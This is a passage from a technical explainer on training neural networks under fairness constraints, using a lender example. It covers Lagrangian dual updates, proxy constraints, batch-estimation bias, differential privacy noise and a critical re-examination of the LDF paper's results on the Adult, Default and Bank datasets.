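2. Set the multiplier μ of every constraint on sets of predictions to 0.
3. Repeat the remaining lines in each epoch.
4. Go through the subsets of the data to which the constraints apply.
5. Compute the current network's predictions for everyone in the subset.
6. Move the weights one step of gradient descent on the loss plus all penalties.
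7. At the end of the epoch, add to each λ a step size s times its violation, summed over all the records.
8. Add to each μ a step size t times the violation of its set constraint.

The fairness problem has no constraints on single predictions, so lines 1 and 7 have no effect, and μ is the multiplier on the mean-score gap. The subset in line 4 must contain people from both groups. A single subset covering the whole dataset, taken literally, would mean one weight update per epoch, so the program presumably uses smaller batches.

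Lines 7 and 8 are dual ascent. In the lender's example, with a step size of 2 and full training to the minimum in every round, they would work like this:

| Round | Multiplier | Gap after training | Cross-entropy | Added to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 2 × 0.200 = 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.520 | 2 × 0.100 = 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.545 | 2 × 0.050 = 0.10 |
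| 4 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.561 | 2 × 0.025 = 0.05 |

Each round halves the remaining gap, and the multiplier approaches 0.8. The real algorithm makes only one pass through the data before each multiplier update, so the weights usually lag behind the minimum for the current multiplier.

### A multiplier that cannot fall

A violation is never negative and the step size is positive, so the multiplier in this form can never fall. Suppose the gap for the lender's network stays at 0.20 for five epochs before it starts to shrink. With a step size of 2, the multiplier rises by 0.4 each epoch and reaches 2.0, although 0.8 would have been enough, and it stays at 2.0 or higher for the rest of training.

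In the example, an oversized multiplier is harmless because the minimum is still at d = 0. In actual training, the kink in the absolute gap lets updates overshoot zero, and a larger multiplier makes them overshoot further. Each overshoot leaves a small violation, so the multiplier keeps rising.

Tran and colleagues, who also use absolute gaps and one multiplier update per epoch, add a cap. After each update, the program reduces any multiplier above a preset maximum to that maximum. The cap also limits how much noise their privacy protection needs. That amount depends on how far one person's group membership can change the gradient of the penalty, which they prove is at most

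2 × C × cap ÷ (size of the smallest group in the batch − 1)

where C is a limit that the program imposes on the gradient of each person's score. Doubling the cap therefore doubles the noise needed for the same privacy. But a cap can also be too low. With a cap of 0.6, the lender's gap would never shrink below 0.05.

The alternative is to subtract a tolerance from the gap and keep the sign of the result:

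new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (gap − tolerance))

With a tolerance of 0.05 and a step size of 2, a gap of 0.15 raises the multiplier by 0.20 and a gap of 0.02 lowers it by 0.06. The lender can then recover from an early overshoot and can allow a small gap instead of requiring none.

Padala and Gujar (2018) trained neural networks this way in *FNNC*, two years before Fioretto and colleagues' Lagrangian dual framework. Their penalty is the multiplier times the difference between the batch's mean-score gap and a tolerance. Each iteration takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the total loss and another on the multiplier to raise it. On 24,000 training records, their batches of 1,000 and maximum of 5,000 epochs would allow 120,000 multiplier updates. The Lagrangian dual framework makes 100 in its fairness experiments, if it updates once per epoch.

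Padala and Gujar use a surrogate, since they compute the gap from predicted probabilities, although they say their method needs none. Their printed optimisation problem also omits the condition that the multiplier be non-negative. A program needs that condition because a negative multiplier would reward a wider gap.

### The published step size

Fioretto and colleagues report a multiplier step size of 0.0001 and 100 epochs for the fairness experiments. The gap can't exceed 1, so with one update per epoch the multiplier can't exceed

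100 × 0.0001 × 1 = 0.01

They compared the method with a fixed penalty with a weight of 1.0, at least 100 times the multiplier. In the lender's example, a multiplier of 0.01 would only reduce the gap from 0.20 to 0.1975. Yet the published DT index was far below the unconstrained network's on two of the three datasets, and such a small penalty is very unlikely to have caused that difference.

Either the program updated the multiplier more often, or it summed the violation over many records, or the published settings are incomplete. The Adult dataset had 30,000 records, 80% of them for training. If the gap averaged 0.10 over the 100 epochs, the multiplier would end up at very different values:

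| How the program updates the multiplier | Final multiplier |
|---|---|
| Once per epoch | 0.001 |
| Once per batch of 64 | 0.375 |
| Once per epoch, with the gap counted once for each of 24,000 records | 24 |

The batch size of 64 comes from the energy experiments, because the description of the fairness experiments gives none.

Some evidence supports the sum. Fioretto and colleagues call the fairness step size s, which appears in line 7, where the algorithm sums over records. Line 8, for constraints on sets, uses t and has no sum. The energy experiments also used 0.0001, and there the algorithm would have summed over 3,200 training cases. But the s could be a slip in notation, and 24 seems a very heavy penalty. The experiment code would show which update was used. Without it, anyone reproducing the results should treat the step size as unknown and tune it.

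### What duality guarantees

For any fixed nonnegative multiplier, the minimum of the loss plus the signed penalty is a lower bound on the lowest loss achievable under an upper-limit constraint, because any solution within the limit has a penalty of zero or less. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the highest such bound. When the loss and the constraints are convex, and under some general conditions, the highest bound equals the constrained optimum, so there is no duality gap. At the right multiplier, the constrained optimum then also minimises the penalised loss.

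A neural network's loss is not convex, so all of this can fail. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which the loss is cos x, x lies between 0 and π/2, and sin x must be at most 0.6. The best choice is x ≈ 0.64, with a loss of 0.8, but no multiplier makes this point the minimum of the loss plus the signed penalty. A multiplier below 1 puts the minimum at x = π/2, which violates the limit, and a multiplier above 1 puts it at x = 0, where sin x is 0, well under the limit, but the loss is 1.

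| Solution | Loss | Limited quantity |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x = π/2 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 0.64, the best single choice | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| x = π/2 with probability 0.6, otherwise x = 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 on average |

The highest lower bound here is 0.4, so the duality gap is 0.4. Dual ascent never settles either, even if every round finds the exact minimum. While the multiplier is below 1, the solution exceeds the limit by 0.4 and the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 1, the solution is 0.6 below the limit and the multiplier falls. Over many rounds, the solution is at π/2 about 60% of the time, which matches the random mixture in the last row.

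Cotter and colleagues treat training as a game in which one player chooses the network's weights to lower the penalised loss and the other chooses the multipliers to raise it. In non-convex problems there may be no pair of fixed choices that neither player can improve on alone, but an equilibrium exists if the players can randomise. Drawing a network at random from those produced during training gives a nearly optimal loss and nearly meets the constraints on average. Their proof, like the one for Agarwal and colleagues' reweighting method, assumes a solver that finds a nearly optimal classifier in every round.

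Storing hundreds of networks would be impractical, but Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most m + 1 networks is enough for m constraints. The program measures every saved network's loss and violations, then solves a linear program for the best probability of using each one. Suppose the lender has one network with a 15% error rate and a gap of 0.12, and another with an 18% error rate and no gap. To keep the average gap at 0.03, it uses the first for a random quarter of applicants and the second for the rest, for an overall error rate of 17.25%. The smaller mixture still has the drawbacks of deciding people's loans by lot.

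The violation form does better in the cosine example, at least in theory. Once the multiplier is above 2, the loss plus the multiplier times max(0, sin x − 0.6) has its minimum at exactly x = 0.64. This form does not require mixing solutions, and a multiplier that never falls does no harm. In this respect the Lagrangian dual framework resembles the classical penalty methods of optimisation, which put increasing weight on violations.

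Gradient descent may still miss that minimum. With the multiplier starting at zero, x first moves towards π/2, where sin x has zero slope. The penalty's gradient is therefore zero there, however large the multiplier becomes. The multiplier would then keep growing only because training was stuck, although Ramirez and colleagues suggest that endless growth often means the constraint is impossible to satisfy.

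### Damping the oscillation

The signed multiplier is a running total of past violations, and it can overshoot because it responds late. Engineers call a controller of this kind integral control. A proportional-integral (PI) controller adds a term for the current violation, so the penalty weakens as soon as the gap shrinks, before the running total has time to adjust. Ramirez and colleagues describe this as equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared term to the loss:

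loss + λ × d + (κ ÷ 2) × d²

In the lender's example, with the ordinary signed form and a step size of 10, the gap goes from 0.20 to −0.30 to 0.45, and the swings keep growing. With κ = 8 and the same step size, the gap shrinks from 0.067 to 0.011 to 0.002.

In the cosine problem, where the undamped method does not converge, PI updates found the right solution at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. The damping coefficient had to be large enough, which makes it one more setting to choose. The theory also guarantees convergence only from starting points near the solution.

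Cooper, an open-source library for constrained deep learning, and Google's TensorFlow Constrained Optimization both support Lagrangian methods, so programmers don't have to write these updates from scratch. The *Position* paper's three authors also worked on Cooper, so they have some stake in the approach they recommend.

### Letting the exact index set the multiplier

Everything so far uses the surrogate twice, to update the weights and to update the multiplier. Since only the weight update needs a gradient, the program can set the multiplier from the DT index itself. Cotter and colleagues call the surrogate a proxy constraint when it serves only the weight update, an idea that also appears in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018). For the lender, the two updates would be:

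weights: lower cross-entropy + multiplier × mean-score gap

multiplier: add step size × (DT index − tolerance), but never go below zero

Basing the multiplier on the index helps when the surrogate is too strict. In an earlier example, both groups had positive rates of 50%, but their average scores were 0.65 and 0.35. A multiplier based on the index would not rise, but one based on the mean-score gap of 0.30 would keep rising, and training would give up accuracy to fix a disparity in positive rates that doesn't exist.

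The opposite error is harder to correct. In the earlier case, everyone in group A scores 0.55 and group B is split between 0.95 and 0.15, so the mean-score gap is zero but the index is 0.50. The multiplier now rises, but the absolute gap it multiplies is already at its minimum, so the weights don't respond. The lender would need two one-sided constraints, one limiting A's positive rate minus B's and one limiting B's minus A's. The first would keep pushing A's average score below B's for as long as A's positive rate is too high.

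Cotter and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture of networks nearly meets the exact constraints, with a loss nearly as low as the best network that meets the surrogate constraints. Their theorem requires a stricter rule for updating the multipliers than ordinary dual ascent. It also requires a surrogate that is never smaller than the exact constraint. Average scores don't qualify, because a person who scores 0.55 counts as a whole approval in the index but adds only 0.55 to the total being averaged. A lender could still use the mean-score gap as a proxy, but without the guarantee.

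In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) applied proxy constraints to pruning, which removes most of a network's weights so that it can run on devices such as phones. Pruning often reduces accuracy much more for some groups than for others. Their constraints allowed each group's drop in accuracy to exceed the overall drop by no more than a tolerance. Accuracy has the same flat steps as the DT index, so they trained the weights using differences in cross-entropy and set the multipliers using actual accuracy.

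One test removed 90% of the weights from a network that predicts race from photographs of faces, with groups defined by race and gender. These are the results on the training data:

| Method | Largest excess loss of accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.0 points | 98.1% |
| Matching the groups' losses | 2.4 points | 98.3% |
| Proxy constraints, tolerance of 3 points | 1.0 point | 96.2% |

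The proxy method and loss matching both met the limit, but loss matching was more accurate. At 92.5% sparsity, loss matching left an excess of 8.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the proxy method. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the exact multiplier, because the methods also impose different constraints. The advantages were much smaller on new data.

### Constraints or fixed penalties

A fixed penalty does not use dual ascent. The lender chooses a weight, trains once, and tries another weight if the result is unsatisfactory. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is the wrong default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is that there may be no weight that gives the constrained optimum, as in the cosine example.

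They also object that finding a good penalty weight can require repeated training. A limit of 0.05 on a gap is easy to interpret, but the lender has to train the network and measure the result to learn what a penalty weight of 0.6 does. In one of their examples, which required removing at least half of a network's weights, finding a suitable penalty weight took seven complete training runs.

In another of their experiments, which is close to matching average scores, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a Lagrangian multiplier, 15 reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty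 that met it. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. Updating the multiplier made each run take about 5% longer.

Their remaining argument is that an explicit limit makes a lender more accountable than a penalty weight does. A lender that relaxes its limit from 0.05 to 0.10 has visibly changed its policy. Halving a penalty weight may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning.

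These arguments apply only partly to the fixed penalty that Fioretto and colleagues tested. Ramirez and colleagues exclude classical methods that penalise violations, and a fixed weight on the absolute gap does penalise a violation. Since the target is zero, a large enough weight can in principle close the gap, as any weight above 0.8 did in the lender's example. The weight is still hard to choose, because too small a weight leaves a gap and a very large one makes training unstable. The argument from plain meaning is also weaker if the limit applies to average scores, because a mean-score gap of 0.05 doesn't imply a DT index of 0.05, a difficulty that proxy constraints avoid.

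A fixed penalty is a reasonable choice when fairness is one aim among several and the lender has no particular limit in mind. It fits into any training program and avoids the oscillation that a moving multiplier can cause. It can also perform well with some tuning. Kliachkin and colleagues predicted incomes in Virginia census data while limiting differences in average loss between five marital-status groups. A fixed penalty with a weight of 0.4 performed about as well as three constrained algorithms, although the resulting model eventually violated one of the constraints on test data.

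Choosing the fixed penalty's weight required preliminary runs, and the results were sensitive to it. The constrained algorithms also needed tuning. The augmented Lagrangian variant in that comparison had five settings, but its results were less sensitive to them than the fixed penalty's results were to its one weight.

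## Estimating group averages from batches and on new data

The penalty and the multiplier both depend on the two groups' average scores, which the program usually estimates from a batch of a few dozen people. Small batches tend to make a fair network look unfair, but a network can look fairer on the full training data than it will be with new applicants.

### A penalty that depends on everyone

Cross-entropy is an average of individual losses, so a random batch of any size gives the right value on average, and the right gradient.

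The signed gap between two groups' average scores can take the same form. Group A makes up 60% of the lender's 1,000 borrowers and group B 40%. If each member of A contributes score ÷ 0.6 and each member of B contributes −score ÷ 0.4, the average contribution is A's average score minus B's. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) write a group constraint this way, assuming the groups' shares are known in advance.

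The absolute value prevents this decomposition. Its slope is 1 if group A has the higher average score and −1 if group B does, so whether the penalty pushes an applicant's score up or down depends on everyone else's scores. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) points out that a single person gives no meaningful estimate of such a penalty. A batch that lacks one of the groups can't provide one either, and if a group makes up 1% of the data, 53% of random batches of 64 contain none of its members.

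### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a batch of 64 people includes 6 from the smaller group. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups, and the true averages are equal. The batch averages will still differ by chance, and the standard deviation of that difference is

0.3 × √(1/6 + 1/58) = 0.129

The difference is roughly normal, so its expected absolute value is about 0.80 times this, or 0.10. Larger batches with the same proportions reduce it:

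| Batch size | Members of the smaller group | Expected gap when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 0.103 |
| 256 | 24 | 0.051 |
| 1,024 | 96 | 0.026 |
| 4,096 | 384 | 0.013 |

Batch estimates overstate the gap most when the groups are near parity. In batches of 64, the estimate averages 0.21 when the true gap is 0.20, but 0.11 when the true gap is 0.05. *Metrizing Fairness* proves that the bias is upward for a broad family of distances between groups' scores.

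This bias can raise a multiplier even when there is no true gap between groups. With 24,000 training records, batches of 64 and 100 epochs, a program that updates the multiplier after every batch makes 37,500 updates. At a step size of 0.0001, the multiplier for a network with perfect parity would reach about 0.39, slightly higher than it would for a constant true gap of 0.10 measured exactly. Subtracting a tolerance of 0.05 would slow the rise but not stop it, because the average measured gap would still exceed the tolerance.

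The extra weight does some harm. At parity, the expected penalty in these batches is the multiplier times 0.34 times the standard deviation of the scores, so training can lower it by moving everyone's scores closer together. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.2 would cut the expected penalty by a third without making the network any fairer, and the scores would separate repayers from defaulters less clearly.

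*Metrizing Fairness* tested the effect of the bias by training the same networks with biased and unbiased gradients. In a regression task with biased gradients and batches of 4, the test loss levelled off at a fairly high value after about 500 samples. With batches of 50, it was still falling after 4,000 samples. With unbiased gradients, the loss quickly became low even with batches of 4. On a classification dataset with 1,413 training records, the results depended heavily on batch size with biased gradients and hardly at all with unbiased ones.

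The problem isn't always serious. *FairGrad* (2022) describes a method that adjusts each example's weight according to the fairness level in the current batch. On CelebA, its linear models were fair at every batch size tested. The paper still recommends larger batches, because they made fairness slightly more consistent from run to run.

### Better estimates during training

Larger batches are the simplest remedy. *fairret* (2023), which presents a library of fairness penalties, warns that estimates of the groups' rates are poor when batches are too small. Each batch must contain enough members of the smallest group, so a dataset with a very small minority needs larger batches.

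Stratified batches contain a fixed number of people from each group, so no group goes missing. Stratifying alone does not remove the bias, because the example with 6 and 58 people already had fixed numbers. Drawing 32 from each group would reduce the expected chance gap from 0.10 to 0.06, but the program would then have to give the smaller group less weight in the cross-entropy so that its members don't count too heavily.

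Fixed group proportions also matter if the program enforces a limit on the gap in every batch. Suppose one batch has 50 people from A and 10 from B, all scoring 0.8, and another has 10 from A and 50 from B, all scoring 0.2. Neither batch has a gap, but over both batches A averages 0.7 and B averages 0.3. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which limits on each batch guarantee an overall limit. Constant proportions are enough, because they make the overall gap an average of the batches' signed gaps.

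Squaring the gap makes it possible to remove the bias exactly. The expected square of a batch gap is the true gap squared plus, for each group, the score variance divided by the group's number of members in the batch. In the batch of 64, the excess is 0.09/6 + 0.09/58 = 0.017. The program can estimate this excess from the batch and subtract it if each group has at least two members. *Metrizing Fairness* uses the same idea for a squared distance between whole score distributions.

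Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, avoid the problem by rewriting the penalty. For a squared gap d², the equivalent step is

d² = the largest value of 2wd − w² over all w

For a fixed w, the right-hand side is linear in d, so it splits into individual contributions once the group shares are known. The program changes the network's weights to lower the total loss and changes w to raise the penalty term. Lowy and colleagues apply this to a measure of dependence between predictions and groups. They prove that their algorithm converges to an approximate solution at any batch size, even 1. They also found that its advantage over other methods was largest with small batches.

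The slope of a squared penalty shrinks as the gap closes, so a fixed weight usually leaves a small gap. The augmented Lagrangian method compensates for this with a multiplier. The variant that Kliachkin and colleagues tested estimates the violation and its gradient from separate samples, so the errors in the two estimates are independent and the product of the estimates is correct on average.

Running averages reuse earlier batches. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) keeps one for the overall mean loss, because means from small batches made training unstable:

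new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × batch average

If the network stayed the same, applying this formula to the two groups' scores would reduce the gap expected by chance from 0.10 to about 0.007. But the network keeps changing, and the running average takes 69 batches to reflect half of a sudden change.

To update the multiplier, the program can measure the gap on the full dataset, as Tran and colleagues do once per epoch. For the lender, this means scoring 1,000 people without calculating gradients, which takes little compute. The weight updates still use batches, but the program could also take the sign of the gap from the full dataset and multiply each batch's signed gap by it. With stratified batches this removes the bias, although the sign may be out of date by the end of an epoch.

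### From training data to new applicants

Even a gap computed exactly on the training data describes only the people in those data. Because the network was fitted to them, it may have closed the gap partly through patterns that new applicants don't share. For example, it might raise the scores of ten members of group B who have an unusual combination of features. That narrows the gap in training but does little for group B if the combination is rarer among later applicants.

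*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives two requirements for a gap measured on a sample to hold in the population. The network must not have adapted too closely to the sample, and no group can be too small.

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) compared training and test fairness for several methods on COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute. All were noticeably less fair on test data, especially with few training examples. The results in *fairret* are more encouraging for demographic parity. Its penalties showed the same trends on training and test data across four datasets, and overfitting was a clearer problem for fairness measures with more complicated formulas.

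Cotter and colleagues propose choosing the network's weights on one part of the data and the multipliers on another. A network may have thousands of weights, but there is only one multiplier per constraint, so the multipliers are much less prone to overfitting. For an idealised version of the method, they prove a bound on how far constraint violations on the second part can differ from those in the population. The bound is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of people in the second part, and it does not depend on the size of the network.

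Simpler versions were tested on four datasets, with results averaged over 100 random splits. These are the results for the version closest to ordinary Lagrangian training. A negative violation means that the classifier met every constraint with a margin.

| Dataset | Data used for the multipliers | Largest test violation | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Same as for the weights | 0.013 | 15.6% |
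| | Separate half | 0.008 | 16.5% |
| COMPAS | Same as for the weights | 0.029 | 34.9% |
| | Separate half | 0.006 | 37.8% |
| Communities and Crime | Same as for the weights | 0.001 | 18.1% |
| | Separate half | −0.012 | 19.5% |
| Business listings | Same as for the weights | 0.042 | 23.2% |
| | Separate half | 0.041 | 26.7% |

Separate data clearly reduced the violation on three of the four datasets, but made almost no difference on the business listings. The error rose on all four, probably because only half the records were left for training the weights. The networks for Adult and COMPAS were made larger than necessary so that they would overfit. A lender with a small network and plenty of data would probably gain less from the split.

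Another approach includes the expected loss of fairness on new data in the training objective. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives bounds that training can minimise directly, while most earlier guarantees apply only to a finished model.

### Small groups in a test set

A separate test set avoids overfitting, but it has sampling error of its own. Suppose it contains 940 people from group A and 60 from group B, and the true positive rate is 40% in both. The standard error of the measured difference is

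√(0.4 × 0.6/940 + 0.4 × 0.6/60) = 0.065

A 95% interval therefore extends about 0.13 on either side of the measured difference. A lender that measured a DT index of 0.08 could not rule out parity, and the true gap could be 0.10 even if the measured index were zero. To narrow the interval to 0.02 on either side, the lender would need about 2,300 people from group B, even if it knew group A's rate exactly.

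The index is also biased upward here, for the same reason as in a batch. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many common summaries of group differences share this bias, and warn that it can lead developers to add fairness constraints that make a model less useful for everyone. They correct the variance between groups by subtracting the part due to sampling error. For the lender's measured index of 0.08, a similar correction gives √(0.08² − 0.065²), or about 0.05.

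Groups defined by combinations of attributes are even smaller. Lum and colleagues note that some groups defined by race and gender in the Adult dataset have fewer than 50 members, and that many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one member. Excluding such groups makes the measurement more stable but leaves the model's treatment of them unchecked.

### Noise that protects the attribute

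Tran and colleagues' private training method, PF-LD (Private and Fair Lagrangian Dual), adds noise to both the weight updates and the multiplier updates. It guarantees that altering one person's recorded group can change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Their main experiments used ε = 1, which gives a factor of about 2.7, and δ = 0.00001.

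The noise is proportional to the sensitivity, the most that one person's change of group can alter an update. Its limits are as follows, where the cap is the highest multiplier allowed:

weight update: 2 × C_p × cap ÷ (smallest group in the batch − 1)

multiplier update: √2 × C_d ÷ (smallest group in the dataset − 1)

With C_p = 10 and a cap of 1, the limit for the weight update is 4 if the batch has 6 people from the smallest group and 0.21 if it has 96. The multiplier update needs less noise because it uses the full dataset.

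C_p limits the length of the gradient of each person's score, and C_d limits the score itself. If a gradient has length 25 and C_p is 10, the program multiplies that gradient by 0.4. Without a limit, one person could have an unlimited effect on the update, and no finite amount of noise could hide it. Lowering a limit reduces the noise needed but discards information about the gap. In the experiments, C_p values between 10 and 20 gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. On the Bank data, C_d values of 100 and 1,000 made the results fluctuate widely. The main experiments set C_d to 5, but a limit of 1 would leave scores between 0 and 1 unchanged and need only a fifth as much noise.

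The proof for the weight update overlooks the kink in the absolute value. Near parity, moving one person to the other group can change which group has the higher average. This reverses the penalty's gradient, and the size of that jump doesn't shrink as the groups grow. The privacy guarantee is therefore weaker than stated unless the method handles this case separately.

Each noisy update also causes some privacy loss, and these losses add up over the lender's 2,000 weight updates and 100 multiplier updates. Running the program for longer therefore requires more noise per update or a weaker privacy guarantee.

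*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) describes a newer method that builds a table of prediction counts by group for each batch and adds noise to it. The method can compute every group's rate from that one table, however many constraints there are. Rates for small groups remain difficult to estimate, since a count that is off by two in a group of six changes the rate by a third.

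### Missing attributes

If only a fraction r of people report their group, Tran and colleagues divide both sensitivities by r. With 40% reporting, the noise becomes 2.5 times as large, because each remaining person has more influence on the group's average. They write that missing attributes reduce the noise needed, which contradicts their formula. For very small groups, the sensitivity is too low even after dividing by r. If three of six people report their group, the denominator in the weight formula falls from 5 to 2, so the sensitivity rises by a factor of 2.5 rather than 2.

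Tran and colleagues tested the method on the Bank data with 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of the attributes missing, and the fairness violation shrank as more people reported their group. People who don't report their group may also differ from those who do, which would make the averages wrong even without added noise.

The library in *fairret* also accepts a probability of group membership in place of a recorded group, and this probability might come from another classifier. Each person then counts partly towards both averages, which can make the measured gap much smaller than the real one. Suppose two equally large groups have average scores of 0.60 and 0.40. A classifier gives half of the people an 80% chance of belonging to the first group and the other half a 20% chance, and these probabilities are accurate. If the probabilities are unrelated to the scores within each group, the measured gap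 is 0.072 instead of 0.20.

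## Accuracy and fairness in the original experiments

Fioretto and colleagues tested the Lagrangian dual framework (LDF) on three prediction tasks:

- **Adult:** whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000 a year, with race as the protected attribute.
- **Default:** whether a Taiwanese credit-card holder will default, with gender as the protected attribute.
- **Bank:** whether a customer will open a term deposit after a Portuguese bank's marketing call, with age as the protected attribute.

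The networks were small, with three layers and 10 hidden units. Each trained on 80% of the records and made predictions for the other 20%. The experiments repeated this five times, holding out a different fifth each time, and averaged the results (five-fold cross-validation).

The experiments compared four training methods: no constraint, a fixed penalty of weight 1.0, LDF, and a neural version of Zafar and colleagues' method, which limits a covariance with the protected attribute. The last column of the table below gives the change in accuracy from the unconstrained network, in percentage points.

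| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | DT index | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No constraint | 84.23% | 0.1853 | |
| | Fixed penalty | 83.33% | 0.0627 | −0.90 |
| | LDF | 83.35% | 0.0545 | −0.88 |
| | Zafar | 73.28% | 0.1037 | −10.95 |
| Default | No constraint | 81.60% | 0.0162 | |
| | Fixed penalty | 81.82% | 0.0216 | +0.22 |
| | LDF | 81.66% | 0.0101 | +0.06 |
| | Zafar | 63.04% | 0.0109 | −18.56 |
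| Bank | No constraint | 82.57% | 0.4465 | |
| | Fixed penalty | 77.44% | 0.4515 | −5.13 |
| | LDF | 81.35% | 0.1216 | −1.22 |
| | Zafar | 78.60% | 0.0363 | −3.97 |

LDF reduced the index by 71% on Adult and 73% on Bank, and lost about one point of accuracy on each. Fioretto and colleagues concluded that it achieved state-of-the-art fairness with a much smaller loss of accuracy. On Bank, though, Zafar's method reached a much lower index than LDF but lost 2.75 more points of accuracy.

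Fioretto and colleagues did not publish standard deviations, but Tran and colleagues did a few months later for similar networks. The parity gap of their unconstrained network had a standard deviation between folds of 0.007 on Adult and 0.034 on Bank, so LDF's reductions of 0.13 and 0.32 are very unlikely to be due to chance. The accuracy losses are less certain because accuracy on Bank had a standard deviation of 0.7 points between folds, although a five-fold average varies less.

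The results on Default are weak evidence about any of the methods, because there was almost no disparity to remove. Suppose a network predicted default for 10% of people, with equal numbers of men and women and 6,000 people in each test fold. Even with perfect parity in the population, the measured index would average about 0.006 by chance. LDF's 0.0101 is not far above that, and the fixed penalty's increase from 0.0162 to 0.0216 may well be noise.

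### Predicting "no" for everyone

A classifier that predicts "no" for everyone has a positive rate of zero in every group, so its DT index is zero. Its accuracy equals the share of people whose true label is negative. Any method that gives up accuracy for a lower index should at least be more accurate than this classifier.

The *uci census codebook*, a copy of the notes that accompany Adult, gives the share earning $50,000 or less as 76.07%, or 75.22% excluding records with unknown values. For Default, the dataset library OpenML lists 23,364 of 30,000 people (77.88%) in the larger class, those who did not default.

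The unconstrained network therefore beats the constant prediction by 8 or 9 points on Adult, and LDF loses about a tenth of that advantage. On Default, the unconstrained network's advantage is only 3.7 points, and LDF keeps all of it.

A harder test is to mix the two classifiers. Suppose a program uses the unconstrained network for a random share q of people and predicts "no" for the rest. Both groups' positive rates shrink by the factor q, and so does the index:

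index of the mixture = q × index of the network

accuracy of the mixture = q × accuracy of the network + (1 − q) × accuracy of the constant prediction

Matching LDF's index of 0.0545 on Adult requires a q of 0.29. The mixture is then about 78% accurate, whichever figure is used for the constant prediction, compared with 83.35% for LDF. On Default, the mixture that matches LDF's index is 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.66% for LDF. LDF therefore does considerably better on Adult than a crude method of sacrificing accuracy for parity. Its advantage on Default is smaller and depends on an index that is hard to distinguish from chance.

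The unconstrained network is not especially accurate. The codebook lists error rates for 16 older algorithms on Adult, and nine of them beat the network's 84.23% accuracy. The best, a version of naive Bayes, reached 85.95%. Those algorithms used a different train-test split, but the choice of standard classifier seems to affect accuracy on Adult at least as much as LDF's constraint does.

### The weak results for Zafar's method

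Zafar's method did worse than the constant prediction on both Adult and Default. On Adult it was about two points less accurate, and its index was 0.10, compared with zero for the constant prediction. On Default it was almost 15 points less accurate.

The problem more likely lies in the neural implementation than in the method itself. Zafar and colleagues studied logistic regression, and Tran and colleagues used that version in their later comparison. On Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, the logistic regression version was 82.7% accurate with a parity gap of 0.039, while an unconstrained network was 84.8% accurate with a gap of 0.181. The constraint version's gap was therefore nearly 80% smaller, with accuracy about two points lower. The private version of LDF had a smaller gap of 0.019 but was less accurate, at 79.9%.

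The neural version could have gone wrong in at least two ways. Fioretto and colleagues describe it as limiting the covariance between the protected attribute and the loss, whereas the constraint for demographic parity uses the decision score. If they implemented it as described, it pushed towards equal average losses, which can still leave groups with very different positive rates. Alternatively, training may have been unstable, as Bendekgey and Sudderth found for another linear fairness penalty. Either way, the results on Adult and Default are weak evidence that LDF is better than a well-implemented covariance constraint.

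### Which Bank data?

The published accuracy on Bank is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the data. Fioretto and colleagues describe 41,188 records with 20 attributes, which matches one of the four files on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page. According to *fairret*, only 4,640 customers in that file opened a deposit. Predicting "no" for everyone would therefore be 88.7% accurate, which is higher than any of the four classifiers achieved and six points higher than the unconstrained network.

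Ordinary models do much better than that on the file. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports accuracies of 91.1% for logistic regression and 90.9% for a decision tree with at most three questions per person. An unconstrained neural network should at least match the constant prediction.

One explanation is that the experiments used a smaller and more balanced file. Tran and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the LDF paper, used a version of Bank with 11,162 records. This is an inference, but there are several reasons to believe it:

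- Their unconstrained network was 80.0% accurate, close to the 82.57% in the LDF paper and far from 91%.
- Zafar's method was 78.0% accurate with a gap of 0.030 in their experiments, and 78.6% accurate with an index of 0.0363 in the LDF paper.
- Fioretto and colleagues cite Zafar's paper for the dataset, so they may have taken its size from there rather than from the file they used.

None of UCI's four files has 11,162 records, so somebody probably made the smaller version by removing records from one of them. The source is probably the older file, with 45,211 records, because it has 16 input features, which leaves the 15 that Tran and colleagues report if they set age aside. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that this file has 7.55 customers without a new deposit for each customer with one. That makes about 5,290 customers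 with a deposit. If the smaller version kept all of them, they would make up 47% of it, and predicting "no" for everyone would be only 53% accurate.

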